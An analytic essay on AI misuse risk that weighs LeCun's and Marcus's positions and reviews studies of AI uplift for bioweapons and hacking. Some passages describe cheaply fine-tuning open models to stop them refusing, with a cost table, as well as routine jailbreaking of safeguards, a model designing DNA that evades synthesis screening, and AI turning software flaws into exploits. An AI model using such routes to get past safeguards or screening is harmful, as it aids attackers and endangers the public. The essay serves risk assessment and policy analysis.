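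According to 4o4 AI, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, guessed that running an open model on the scale of Anthropic's Mythos, with about 8 trillion parameters, would take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost roughly $10,000 a day.

Adapting a model can take far less computation than training it from scratch, because the computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text the model trains on. In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that developers typically train a large language model on 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. An attacker who wanted to stop the model from refusing requests might retrain it on 10 million tokens, say 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, which would take about a millionth of the computation.

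| What the attacker does | Chips | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model from scratch | 2,000 for 50 days | $10 million |
| Runs a Mythos-sized model that he has downloaded | 100 for one day | $10,000 |
| Retrains a downloaded model on 10 million tokens | 2.4 hours of one chip's work | $10 |

The 50 days and the 10 million tokens are guesses, and the table uses the same price per chip throughout. The last figure also leaves out failed attempts and the need to rent enough chips at once to hold the whole model in memory. Even if that figure is a thousand times too low, adapting a model would still cost a thousandth as much as training one.

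Lambert's conclusion is closer to LeCun's. He thinks not everyone who downloads the weights can afford serious use of a model this large, and $10,000 a day would put off most lone criminals. But an attacker can often use a smaller model, or pay a hosting company that spreads the cost of the chips over many customers. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack with an open-weight model cost $46 or less. A hosting company may notice the abuse, though, so using one is cheaper but less secret than running the model privately.

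LeCun himself has since made most of the points needed to answer his 2023 claim. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said at the UN in June 2026 that training a model and running it take very different hardware, that small models can sometimes run locally, and that anybody can fine-tune an open model for their own purposes. He was thinking of farmers and governments, and he also said that the cost of running models must fall by a factor of 20 to 100 before they can serve a population like India's. A criminal, however, needs to run a model only for himself.

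The claim that misuse requires talent is more convincing. Training on ten thousand examples can stop a model from refusing requests, but it probably can't teach the model virology it never learned. Adding a new ability takes good data and the skill to use it. For hacking, though, models already have much of the ability. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* reports that a 26-year-old allegedly broke into several South Korean banks using a Chinese open-source AI tool and Anthropic's Claude Code. He may have been unusually gifted, but he doesn't seem to have needed a secret data centre.

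The remark about China has held up least well. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, the leading open models came from Chinese labs by 2026, despite the embargo.

LeCun may have meant something narrower, since Business Insider presents his remark as an answer to the fear that terrorists could take over the world with open-source AI. A group with that ambition would presumably need better AI than everyone else's, and 2,000 GPUs would, if anything, be too few for that. But poisoning a city or shutting down a hospital doesn't require the best AI.

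### My good AI against your bad AI

In the January 2024 interview, TIME asked LeCun what made him sure that open release would not favour attackers over defenders. He cited a new study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which he said found that current systems did not make it any easier to come up with a recipe for a bioweapon. He conceded that "future systems are a different story". For those, he saw a choice between keeping the technology secret and opening it up as widely as possible, and he preferred the second so that progress would be fast and the bad guys would always trail behind. He said that if somebody built a harmful AI, smarter and better-behaved AIs would take it down, much as police and armies deal with violent people.

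The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have such a monopoly in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI.

The gun comparison does little to support his argument. The American police and army are much better armed than any private citizen, so no gunman is going to take over the country, but one can still kill twenty people before they arrive. Better AI in good hands may likewise be effective against someone who wants to seize power but not against someone who only wants to kill.

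The two halves of LeCun's argument are also in some tension. If companies publish their best models, attackers can download them on the same day as everyone else, so the defenders' advantage has to come from something other than the model, such as having more people, more chips and access to the systems they are protecting.

By 2026 LeCun was relying on those advantages. At the United Nations he asked whether the good guys were faster, smarter, better and more numerous than the bad guys, and answered "certainly yes". He said that an AI system that can find weaknesses in other people's computers can find them in yours first, so the same system can be used to defend against the attacks it makes possible.

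He is probably right that defenders are more numerous and better funded, but that isn't always enough. For example, a program might have 100 flaws. The defender's AI has a 95% chance of finding each one, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker's AI has only a 30% chance of finding each one. If all these chances are independent, the attacker still has a 78% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed (1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.3)^100 ≈ 0.78). But if the attacker's AI finds only easy flaws, and the defender's AI has already found all of those, the attacker's chance is zero. So the argument depends on how much the flaws found by the two AIs overlap, and on whether the defender fixes the ones it finds.

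LeCun added that breaking into a system is a long way from bringing down the electrical grid, which he called a good James Bond scenario that doesn't happen in reality. Hackers did black out parts of Ukraine in December 2015, but the power was back within hours, so the case fits his broader point that a successful intrusion usually falls far short of a catastrophe.

### The 2026 keynote

In his keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week on 23 June 2026, LeCun spoke mostly about who will control information. He expects people to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants. He said it would be very dangerous for culture, democracy and human rights if a handful of companies in the United States and China owned those assistants. His remedy is open models, including one that many countries would train together under Project Tapestry without handing over their data.

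LeCun described misuse as an argument people use against openness. He called the dangers widely overstated and compared restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the 15th century. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He also said there that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too, according to French Tech Journal.

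LeCun could accept a fairly high estimate of misuse and still favour open release. In 2023 he told TIME that the benefits were so overwhelming that society might want to live with some nefarious uses. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that the concentration of power through proprietary AI is a much bigger danger than everything else. But in the keynote he compared openness only with a ban on open-source AI, not with withholding a few especially dangerous models, which would hardly threaten democracy.

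In the conversation after the keynote, LeCun said the danger of bioweapons is "hugely overestimated". He argued that LLMs almost never tell you anything you couldn't find in a textbook or a library, and that they only speed up access to that information and give more people access to it. He also said that a recipe for a bioweapon is relatively easy to get, but building one is incredibly complicated, "particularly if you don't want it to kill yourself".

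This is a better resource argument than the one about GPUs, because it concerns the resources the attack itself requires. But wider access matters, because it could raise both the number of people who try and their chance of success in the formula for marginal risk, N × (q − p) × H. Unlike a library textbook, an AI can use a description of your failed experiment to suggest what went wrong. The fear of killing oneself also won't deter everyone, since some terrorists intend to die.

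LeCun's own keynote suggests that his reasoning about knowledge applies even less well to hacking. He said that LLMs are smart in two areas, coding and mathematics, where they can invent new things "a little bit", because a computer can automatically check whether a program or a proof is correct. An attack on a computer is also a program, and the attacker finds out very quickly whether it works. So for software, LeCun can't argue that AI only repeats what is in the library, and he has to rely on the defenders instead.

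He also does not think companies can prevent misuse by training their models to refuse. He said you can always jailbreak an LLM, meaning that some prompt its designers did not imagine will get it to answer a question it should refuse.

LeCun hopes to do better with the systems he is now developing, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would use its world model to search for actions that fulfil the objective it is given. The safety guardrails would be part of the search, so no prompt could bypass them. If this works and the world model is accurate, as he says it must be, this design might do much to prevent loss of control. It would do less to prevent misuse, because someone who runs an open copy on his own machines controls the search procedure and could delete the guardrails.

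### Marcus and mediocre AI

In his March 2023 essay "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", Marcus complained that much of the literature equates AI risk with the risk from superintelligent machines. His immediate worry was instead "MAI risk", his term for the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. In his view, the danger depends on how many people use such AI and how much of the world it can reach. The company Adept, for example, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any software.

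As a small example of what a mediocre system can do, Marcus cited OpenAI's observation that an LLM could trick a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. He argued that a bad actor could use such a system to cause all kinds of mayhem. He also quoted a report in which Europol, the European police agency, expected LLMs to make phishing faster, more convincing and more common. He suggested that terrorism with the help of LLMs, perhaps combined with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of pathogens worse than Covid-19. He said he had no idea how likely any of this was, only that the probability was not zero.

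Mediocre AI poses two different dangers, accidents and misuse. An unreliable system may cause an accident if a company connects it to important software, but a criminal who uses the same system has to deal with its errors himself. Marcus shows that a system need not be intelligent to be dangerous, but this doesn't mean that its mistakes give no protection against misuse.

How much an AI's errors protect against misuse depends on whether the criminal can catch them. If a task has 20 steps and an AI gives correct instructions for each step 95% of the time, a novice who follows them blindly gets everything right 36% of the time (0.95^20). If he can see at once when a step has failed and ask again, and the second answer is also right 95% of the time, his chance rises to 95% (0.9975^20). Hackers can often catch errors this way, because they can see whether the code runs. Mistakes in laboratory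 work are harder to catch, since they may not show until days later, if at all. Marcus's argument is therefore more convincing for fraud and hacking than for the pathogens he mentions.

In June 2023, Marcus described a more specific route to nuclear war. In an interview that the Taipei Times published, he imagined people using AI to manipulate the markets and cause mayhem. Americans might then blame the Russians, who had nothing to do with it, and the conflict could escalate. The attackers would need no superweapon, and they would need AI only for the first step. Governments would then have to make several bad mistakes in a row, which is a reason to think the whole sequence unlikely, though Marcus didn't claim otherwise. Something a little like the middle of this sequence may already have happened by accident. According to Big Technology, armed American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship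 before the military realised that it was acting on a chatbot's inaccurate output.

In the same interview, Marcus said fears of extinction could be overblown. He had signed an open letter in March calling for a pause in AI development, but he did not sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many AI scientists and executives endorsed that spring. His doubts about extinction are consistent with his fears about nuclear war, because humanity would survive a war that killed a hundred million people, though it would be a catastrophe. His calm about extinction is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thinks catastrophic misuse is.

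Marcus compared misuse and loss of control in an imaginary conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, in October 2023. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, fears that machines may take over. Marcus wrote that he was "much more worried about bad actors deliberately misusing AI", though he agreed that nobody can fully rule out a takeover.

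A month later, in *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk*, Marcus wrote that nobody knows for sure that open-weight release won't have serious consequences, for example through bioweapons or misinformation. Yet he saw a giant company, evidently Meta, pushing ahead as fast as it could, apparently without outside oversight and without waiting for scientific consensus. He wanted more patience in comparing the risks and benefits.

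Marcus's complaint is more about who decides than about how great the danger is. No one can prove that a new technology will have no serious consequences, so if Marcus required such proof, he would have to oppose almost every release, open or closed. He would do better to ask for evidence on specific dangers, such as tests of whether a model helps people make pathogens. Still, open release is irreversible, which supports his call for patience.

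### Where they part

At the United Nations, LeCun said that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe but not that smart, "and so they're not that dangerous". He thinks a system's limited intelligence limits the harm that people can do with it. Marcus agrees that LLMs are unsafe and not that smart, but he doesn't think LeCun's conclusion follows, because he thinks the harm depends mainly on what those people and the system can access.

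LeCun and Marcus also disagree about what to do while nobody knows who is right. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear "pretty quickly", as he says they generally have with earlier technologies. He fears the companies that would control AI if governments restricted it. Marcus also distrusts those companies, but he thinks governments should supervise them.

LeCun's conclusion has not changed since 2023, but his reasons have. In 2023 he stressed how few people had the chips and how little misuse anyone had seen. In 2026 he put more weight on how hard it is to build a weapon and how strong the defenders are. He also said in January 2024 that LLMs can't invent new things, but by June 2026 he made an exception for code and mathematics. He kept his conclusion after he left Meta, which is some evidence that it was never just his employer's, although he told TIME in 2023 that working there coloured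 his opinion "to some extent". He still has a stake in openness through Project Tapestry.

Marcus's position has hardly changed. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, published in April 2026, he repeated that AI does not have to be AGI to cause harm. He called for government oversight of which models companies may release, and for an international agency and treaty, as he had in 2023. If anything, he has become more alarmed. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in October he warned that AI will cost human lives and that the White House's reliance on self-policing leaves infrastructure vulnerable. That warning is about AI in general and covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

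## Experiments on whether AI makes biological attacks easier

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI adds much to the risk of a terrorist releasing a dangerous pathogen, though they do not deny that this might happen one day. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they wrote that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet. They think the hard parts are getting the materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory without infecting yourself, and spreading the pathogen. They conceded that AI might help with those too, since it has some use in almost all knowledge work.

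In their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that AI "may lower some information barriers". But an attacker would still need materials, specialized equipment and tacit know-how, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to put safeguards there, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. They add that these measures help whether or not the risk comes from AI.

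Even if the best place to stop a bioterrorist is outside the model, that doesn't show that AI adds little to his chances. If AI doubled the number of people who could make a pathogen, bioterrorism would be an AI risk in the sense that matters, even if the best response were to screen DNA orders. Whether bioterrorism is an AI risk therefore depends on how much AI adds to an attacker's chances, which researchers can at least partly measure.

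### How to measure what AI adds

Kapoor had already helped to work out a method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step framework for estimating marginal risk, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. They designed it for open-weight models, but it works for others too. Applied to biological weapons, the steps are roughly these:

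1. Say who the attacker is, what resources he has and how he would use the model. A lone student and a state laboratory are different threats.
2. Estimate how great the risk would be without the model.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as the checks that some DNA suppliers make.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the existing risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could improve the defences or build new ones, perhaps with the help of AI.
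6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

An experiment needs a comparison group with ordinary internet access to measure what a model adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 students with a chatbot can explain how a certain toxin works, and 55 of another 100 can do so with a search engine. The chatbot has then added only five percentage points.

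Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against the framework and found six of them incomplete, including the one on biosecurity. They stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. They also cited two studies that did have an internet group, one of them probably the RAND study that LeCun mentioned to TIME. Neither found that a language model significantly improved people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. RAND has since published the opposite view in Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025).

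OpenAI ran the other study. Narayanan and Kapoor praised it in AI Snake Oil for using the internet as a baseline, but they objected that making a weapon takes far more than a few hours of searching for information. They wanted to know whether AI can help someone get a laboratory, reagents and equipment. The objection is fair, but it also means such studies can't show that AI makes no difference to an attack.

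*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review that Kapoor co-wrote, called for more precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm and for realistic experiments with clear controls. The first version, from December 2024, essentially concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. By April 2025, OpenAI was saying its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks.

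### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran an experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, much like the ones the review had asked for. As they report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biological fields. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet.

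Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. Both groups received safety training and four hours of training on how to use AI, but no other instruction. They had to work out for themselves what each task required and which materials to ask for. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

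Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, which was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus).

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the researchers assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
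| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The small difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. AI does seem to have helped with growing cells, where the people who had it also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference is not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it is among the 128 who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). The second comparison is a little less trustworthy because it excludes people who dropped out, possibly for different reasons in the two groups.

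Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA, a task for which the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with AI requested materials sooner than the others, but both groups were about equally likely to request the right ones.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This makes sense if the difficult part is learning skills that are easier to show than to describe. Between weeks two and eight, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

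### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had completed them, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a participant's odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the chance of success from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed the effect if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who could do the work.

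Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% chance it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason to trust it less than the registered one. But it uses much more of the evidence than a comparison of four successes with five.

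In the same model, the estimated advantage for completing all three core tasks is only 1.32, whereas an advantage of 1.4 on each task would grow to nearly 3 over the whole sequence if the advantages multiplied. This is probably because AI helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the participants could do without it, and hardly at all with assembling DNA, where many more of them failed.

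The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made novices several times as capable in the laboratory. But the models could have had any effect from slightly reducing novices' capability to more than doubling it.

The trial also differed from a real attack. Participants received a laboratory and its supplies for free, and they did the tasks separately, some of them in simplified form. Very few people who can complete the tasks under those conditions could build a dangerous virus on their own. But participants were not allowed to study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could keep going for years. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the programs that companies use to block dangerous answers, so the trial is a better guide to an unguarded open-weight model than to a product that a company monitors.

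The trial's largest limitation may be its age. Participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. In October 2026 a bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, still called it the most compelling test so far of whether chatbots can replace vocational training. He concluded that AI wasn't yet a threat to bench scientists' jobs. That is a fair reading of the trial, but the trial doesn't show how a novice would do with the models available by then.

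### Knowing biology and doing it

AI looks far more helpful when the work takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

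The study was fairly small, with 57 participants, only ten of whom did the written tests. The comparison with experts may also favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Still, a fourfold effect is large, and even the bottom of the interval is substantial.

The two studies used models of about the same generation, so better AI does not explain the difference in their results. More likely, AI supplied knowledge but the novices still lacked manual skill, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. The novices in the laboratory trial could consult o3 whenever they liked, but they still didn't have a virologist's skills.

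But some of that gap may close. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them, so the novices were missing some of the help available. Better interfaces, or more experience with AI, might let future novices use more of it. The laboratory trial provides some evidence against this, since the participants who used AI most were not significantly better at growing cells, though they may have used it more because they were struggling.

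Zhang and colleagues also report that nearly 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. This fits the skeptics' low opinion of refusal training, but it also means an attacker who needs only information can probably get it.

### People who already have training

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A virologist using AI is more likely to succeed than someone with no scientific training using the same tools. Developers' own tests also suggest that a user's training matters a great deal.

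Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It had judged Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. Anthropic thought the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.

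Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of one model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic's June 2026 card for them reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the virology troubleshooting test, compared with an average of 0.22 for experts. Given the laboratory trial's results, a high score on that test is not very alarming by itself.

A planning exercise produced more worrying results. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a plan to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the six teams had specialist knowledge of plant diseases. Two of the other three produced better and more feasible plans than any of the teams with that knowledge. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

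The exercise had only six teams, the 72.5 days is a guess, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. But the results suggest that AI can make up for much of the specialist knowledge a user lacks when the user already has general training.

In another exercise, five teams, each with a biologist, used the model to plan catastrophic attacks. They reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the plan, but the least on acquiring and producing the weapon, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider the main obstacles. Every plan had critical gaps. Outside experts graded the plans, but nobody had to carry them out in a laboratory.

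Reviewers also found that the model was too optimistic, preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, and occasionally made errors that would have been disastrous if uncaught. These errors protect society less against experts, who can catch more of them than novices can.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but did not think the model had crossed CB-2. Both can be true because speeding up a team of experts is different from replacing a scarce member of the team, though a faster team may be dangerous too. Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from new weapons low, but higher than for any of its previous models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, complains that Anthropic raised the CB-2 threshold in 2026, from significantly helping attackers in general to replacing world-leading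 specialists. If he is right, a finding that a model is below CB-2 is less reassuring than it was before the change.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that developers have little incentive to discover how much their models could help an attacker. But *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said their best models might substantially help extremists create biological weapons. A company can admit this more easily if it also claims its safeguards prevent such use, but the admission is still some evidence that the models are dangerous without them.

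Chatbots may not be the most important AI tools for someone with training. According to the War on the Rocks article, specialised programs that predict how proteins fold or design new ones matter more for creating altered viruses. A Stanford team trained such a program to design whole viruses, after removing viruses that infect humans from its training data. About 5% of the designs worked, and every working design was at least 92% identical to an existing virus. Skilled people also had to do a lot of laboratory work to produce them. These programs do only narrow tasks, so doubts about whether AI will become generally intelligent are no reason to think them harmless.

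### When a small uplift matters

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that a great many people might be malicious but otherwise average. He argues that if AI gives them all an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually do it. On this view, AI's failure to help most novices is not very reassuring.

The formula for marginal risk, N × (q − p) × H, shows what his argument requires. Suppose that 20 people attempt a biological attack each decade, that a success kills 10 million people, and that AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed. If the chance of success without AI is 1 in 1,000, AI adds 80,000 expected deaths per decade. If it is 1 in a million, AI adds 80. All these numbers are invented except the 1.4, which comes from separate laboratory tasks and may not hold for a whole attack. The laboratory trial gives some evidence about the ratio of q to p, but very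 little about p itself.

The obstacles outside the laboratory make p small, but they don't necessarily make the ratio smaller. If an attacker has only a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of spreading the pathogen, his overall chance falls by a factor of 100 with or without AI. AI still multiplies the remaining chance by 1.4, provided that the steps are independent. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these obstacles matter a great deal, because if p is practically zero for novices, 1.4 times p is too.

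History also suggests that N is small, and that hardly anyone with the skills to carry out a biological attack wants to. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that most public writing on the subject comes from advocacy and policy organisations, which have incentives to emphasise worst cases, and that people who work in the field consider the threat less imminent.

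However, N might grow if AI made attacks easier, since some people who now choose guns might choose pathogens instead. The historical record is too thin to show how likely this is. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, so it is very hard to say whether a lack of knowledge has prevented more.

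### Screening DNA orders

Skeptics would respond to a small uplift by making p smaller for everyone. The main tool is synthesis screening, in which companies that sell custom-made DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

The War on the Rocks article expresses much more worry about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but it also identifies DNA synthesis as the clearest place to intervene. The cells and enzymes needed to grow a virus are in routine use around the world, so an order for them reveals almost nothing, but the DNA shows which virus the customer is making.

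With an uplift of 1.4, screening would return the risk to its level without AI if it stopped only 29% of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded (1 − 1/1.4 ≈ 0.29). Even with an uplift of 2.62, the top of the interval in the laboratory trial, it would need to stop only 62%. This is a strong argument for the skeptics' policy, at least if AI does not also help attackers get past the screening.

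So far, AI may help attackers evade DNA screening a little. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could design DNA that would work and also escape screening. It succeeded for 2 of 10 pathogens against at least one screening method. That fell short of Anthropic's lower level of concern, which a model reaches if it gets past at least one method for all 10 pathogens. A model reaches the higher level if it gets past every method for even one pathogen. Anthropic is not confident that a better score on this test means more success in the real world. But the result means that the effectiveness of screening depends partly on what AI can do, so its designers will have to keep improving it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the designers can use AI for this too.

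A bigger problem is that companies may not have to screen at all. In 2023 President Biden ordered federally funded American researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. President Trump replaced that order with his own before the requirement took effect, but the deadline for a new framework passed without one. According to Transformer, American law did not require anyone to screen orders in February 2026, when two senators had just introduced a bill that would require it. Batalis observed that an attacker wouldn't necessarily need to evade the checks.

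There is at least wide agreement on what to do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost every AI leader it asks in private names a killer pathogen as the biggest worry. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that warned of biological weapons made with AI and called for more safeguards. This is probably the letter that War on the Rocks describes as a call for laws that would make DNA companies screen their orders and keep records. If so, the signers want the same law as Narayanan and Kapoor, despite disagreeing with them about almost everything else in AI.

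Such a law would still leave gaps. A well-funded group could buy its own machines for making DNA, so the War on the Rocks article argues that governments that fail to set up screening should consider export controls on these machines. Customer checks are also least effective against a trained biologist working at a respectable laboratory, who is probably the attacker AI would help most.

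## Tests of AI hacking and the balance between attack and defence

Someone who wants to release a biological virus has to grow it first, which takes laboratory skill. Hackers can do nearly all of their work on a computer, so lacking that skill won't stop them. Skeptics therefore have to rely mainly on the defenders of the computers they attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that powerful AI tools often shift the offence-defence balance towards defenders who have access to them, because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems before anybody exploits them. They therefore think restricting these tools can backfire.

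Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI "often" favours defenders, not that it always does, and they recommended measuring the balance in each domain instead of looking only at what AI can do for an attacker. If some AI ability helped attackers more than defenders, keeping it scarce would make people safer. Restriction might still be unenforceable or illiberal, but it would no longer be counterproductive for the reason they gave. They added that people can shift the balance by investing in defence, so they would probably respond to evidence that attackers had the advantage by recommending that investment before considering restriction.

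### The analogy with fuzzers

Kapoor and Narayanan supported this argument with a historical analogy in their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Programmers have long used *fuzzers*, programs that feed software random input until it breaks. To test a photo viewer, a fuzzer might take a picture file, change a few bytes at random, open the file in the viewer, and repeat a million times. When the viewer crashes, the fuzzer saves the file so that a programmer can look for the mistake. Some of these mistakes would let an attacker run his own code on the victim's computer.

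Testing a program with random input tends to miss flaws that appear only under exact conditions. If a program fails only when a certain 32-bit number equals 7, each random guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of finding the flaw. A *symbolic execution engine* treats the number as an unknown and solves for the values that lead to each part of the program, so it can find the 7 directly.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that both kinds of tool have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and are free for anyone to download. The tools helped defenders more than attackers. A company can run a fuzzer on its own source code before it sells the product, while an attacker usually has to start later and with less information. Most of the development was also paid for by people interested in defence. Google has since added language models to the fuzzers it runs on open-source software, and the resulting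 tools find potential flaws more effectively than traditional methods. Kapoor and Narayanan question whether language models call for extraordinary measures if society has already absorbed tools this powerful.

They don't claim that the earlier transition was painless. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage before companies improved their browsers, operating systems and repair practices, and began paying outsiders to report flaws. But defenders recovered without anyone having to ban fuzzers.

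This is a good answer to the claim that superhuman flaw-finding is a catastrophe by itself, but a weaker one to the worry that AI will carry out the rest of the attack.

### Where AI differs from a fuzzer

A fuzzer only gives its user a file that crashes a program. To rob a bank with that file, the user must work out whether the crash is exploitable, write an exploit that gets past the program's protections, get it onto one of the bank's computers, and find a way from there to the money. Few people can do all this, so free fuzzers were of little use to most criminals. If AI can do the later steps too, the number of capable attackers can rise even if the number of flaws stays the same.

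There is some evidence that AI has become much better at turning software flaws into attacks once they have been found. According to figures that Rob Wiblin relayed from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a flaw in the Firefox browser into a successful attack 1% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Anthropic tested the models on an imitation of Firefox that lacked critical parts of its defences. The 72% is therefore a poor estimate of Mythos's chance against a real browser. But the improvement over the older model is very large, and fuzzers can't do this work, so people have had to do it themselves.

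The speed of repairs is another difficulty for the analogy. A repair protects only the customers who install it, and it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Turning that information into an attack used to take a skilled person some time, which gave customers a chance to update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the remaining customers install the repair every two weeks. If attackers need four weeks to write the attack, 25% of customers are still exposed when it starts. If AI cuts this to one day, 95% are still exposed. Defenders could therefore be worse off than before even if they found every flaw first.

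Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Meeting that deadline is hard for a hospital that first has to check that a fix won't stop a scanner from working.

Many weaknesses also come from how organizations set up their systems rather than from mistakes in code. A fuzzer won't detect that a school uses "password1" for its main server, or that a water company's pump has been reachable from the internet for years. The vendor can't fix such problems for all its customers at once, as it can with a bug. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the NCSC's annual report lists energy among the sectors that still depend on old systems that were never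 meant to be connected to the internet. Criminals who use autonomous hacking tools also seem to look mainly for simple weaknesses of this kind, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

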